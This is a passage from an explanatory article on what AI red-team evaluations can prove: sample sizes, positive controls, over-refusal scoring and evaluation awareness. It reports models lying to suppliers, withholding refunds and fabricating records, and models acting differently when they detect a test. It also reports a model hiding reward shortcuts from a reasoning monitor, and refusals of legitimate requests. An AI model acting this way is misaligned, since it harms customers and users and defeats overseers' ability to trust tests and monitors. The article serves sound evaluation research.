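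Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this kind of calculation to separate the failures that a test of realistic size can rule out from those it can't. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, argues that existing tests are large enough for common failures and far too small for rare ones:

| True failure rate | Failures in 10,000 messages | Chance that 300 tries find none | Tries needed to bring that chance below 5% |
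|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 97% | 29,956 |

Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should change someone's mind. Suppose the developer thinks the leak rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and runs 520 tries, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A clean run has a 0.5% chance at the higher rate and a 7.4% chance at the lower one, so it favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

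Kaur finds that, when failures are common, a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At a rate of 1%, the developer would expect about five leaks in 520 tries, so finding just one also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1. Once the suspected rate falls below about 1 in 750, one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean run.

Comparing two systems takes far more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 tries per system for an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate. The shop's 300 tries could support the claim that the leak rate is probably below 1%, but not that a new prompt made leaks rarer.

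The 300 tries must also be independent. If they are 15 rewordings of each of 20 requests, and results within each group of rewordings have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 8 and the tries are equivalent to about 38 independent ones. The upper bound then rises to roughly 8%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the groups. If a tester adapts each message to the previous reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages.

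Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, and the card did not include the number of bad responses, so the figure cannot show how often users would have received one.

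### Gaps that more tests cannot close

Kaur lists three things a safety test needs before its result can predict behaviour in use: enough independent tries, inputs that represent those the system will meet, and evidence that the system avoids the harm however it is requested, not just when the request is worded in particular ways. More data of the same kind meets only the first requirement.

Even a large test with no failures can be worthless as a prediction if its inputs are unrepresentative. If the shop's 300 requests are all in English and the bot leaks only when customers write in Polish, 30,000 more English requests won't reveal the leak. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. They therefore don't represent ordinary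 use, but they may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

A clean result is also weak evidence of safety if the test would have missed the fault. Suppose a skilled tester's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. The campaign is then 9 times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe one. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone cannot show how strongly a clean result supports safety.

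Kaur recommends estimating the first of these rates with a positive control, a system that the testers know has the fault. The shop can make one by deleting the bot's account-data rule and then checking that the altered bot leaks account data. If the campaign can't extract any data from the altered bot, its failure to extract any from the real bot is very little evidence that the real bot is safe.

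### Refusal is a poor stand-in for safety

Many safety tests send a forbidden request and count a refusal as safe. This method works for some risks, but in the LEST study a refusal was the right thing to check for only 11 of the 29 claims that researchers could test with prompts. The method fails when the harm comes from what a system does during an ordinary task.

Gemini 4 Argon resists attacks well. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that malicious instructions hidden in Gray Swan's prompts succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the weakest model listed. Yet it behaved badly in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026) reports that the testing company Andon Labs found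 the model had fabricated emails, lied to suppliers and withheld refunds for faulty goods. In one case, it reasoned in writing that paying a refund would lower its final score.

The model had no harmful request to refuse. It harmed the customer by refusing a refund that was due. A test that checks a single reply may also miss this kind of failure. The newsletter *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes how, in the same simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then reasoned about whether to pay the $3.50. The model would have passed a test that covered only the promise, so the tester has to check whether the money left the account.

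Counting refusals also rewards a system for refusing legitimate requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests from the earlier study and found that many were harmless. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one was clearly against OpenAI's policy to answer, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers the two allowed requests gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them.

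By this measure, the shop would get a perfect score if its bot refused every request. The developer should therefore also report the share of legitimate requests that the bot refuses. Those requests should include some that resemble forbidden ones, such as a customer's question about how to change a delivery address.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

A model's behaviour in a test is a poor predictor of its behaviour in use if it can tell the two apart and behaves differently as a result. Models can often tell them apart, at least to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one of several recent studies of the question, tested six models and found that each one's internal states distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts.

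Models may tell tests from real use partly by recognising a format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to sort conversations into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.71 and people had scored 0.82. When the team separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.62, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance.

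Nayan and colleagues also sent harmful requests to 35 of the models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those with an added statement that a grader would assess the response. The researchers warn that test results may therefore make models look safer than they are. But compliance was even lower, at 12.2%, when the added statement described the situation as real, so the experiment shows that framing changes behaviour but not that models are generally more careful in tests.

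*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, provides more direct evidence. It measured whether six models respected warnings while working as agents, both in a safety test and in comparable situations from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

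The models' reasoning suggests why. It mentioned a possible test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. When the reasoning correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, the models succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it identified the test as being about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test and real situations matched only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

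Claude Fable 5.2 seems to cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

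Test recognition can therefore make a system look safer or less safe than it is. It also undermines the arithmetic for runs with no failures. If a model recognises all 300 tries as tests and adopts one cautious policy for them, the tries are not independent evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Running 3,000 would mostly measure the same policy more precisely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

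More realistic tests help, but they are hard to build. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model can recognize even a replay of a real conversation as a test if the simulated replies from other software are inconsistent. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts, but Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company doesn't consider realism enough on its own. The shop can check more easily by comparing its test results with a reviewed sample of live messages.

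### A score that improved while the behaviour got worse

Google described a clear case in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related language in the reasoning fell by 61% over the run. Solution features associated with shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

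If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. A monitor that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a 10% improvement, even though there were 26 more shortcuts. A monitor that counted shortcut-related words would report an even larger improvement.

This run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

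A developer can produce a similar effect by overfitting a prompt to the test suite. Suppose the shop's bot has to give a reason for each decision, and a judge fails any reason that doesn't cite the delivery date. The developer edits the prompt until every reason cites the date. The bot may still grant refunds to customers who sound angry and refuse them to polite ones. To find out, the developer would have to keep the order record the same, change the customer's tone and see whether the decision changes.

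### Which safety claims can the tests support?

The cases that the shop adds after failures are still useful, even though they don't represent real traffic. If a case that produced an address leak in March produces one again under a new prompt, the developer has found a real fault without estimating any rate. According to Infobae, OpenAI also uses fixed sets of tasks to compare models and detect regressions, while monitoring real use and running automated agents that search for new failures. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records, which a fixed list of forbidden requests would probably have missed.

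Red teaming can also succeed without producing a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their criticism when its purpose is to find examples of unwanted behaviour. For example, one confirmed leak proves that the bot can leak, however the testers found it.

Other people can also review a test's records if the team keeps enough detail. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier studies was not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. The shop should save every request, setting, reply and verdict, including those from unsuccessful tries, so that others can later regrade the replies under a different success criterion or calculate a one-try rate.

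How much evidence the developer needs depends on the claim:

| Claim about the shop's bot | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It can leak account data | One leak that people have confirmed |
| The leak from March has not returned | Repeated fresh runs of that case on the current version |
| It leaks on fewer than 1% of requests like those in the test, with one try each | About 300 independent requests with no leaks, after people have checked for misses |
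| It leaks in fewer than 1% of replies to customers | The same result on a random sample of live replies |
| A persistent attacker will probably fail | Several independent campaigns that fail against the bot but succeed against a deliberately weakened copy |
| It never reveals a card number | No number of clean tests is enough |

Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for failures too rare to rule out by testing. The shop's bot doesn't need card numbers to apply the refund rule, so the developer can remove them from the order record before the model receives it. The bot can't reveal a stored card number that it never received, and an engineer can verify that the numbers are removed by inspecting the code that builds the record.
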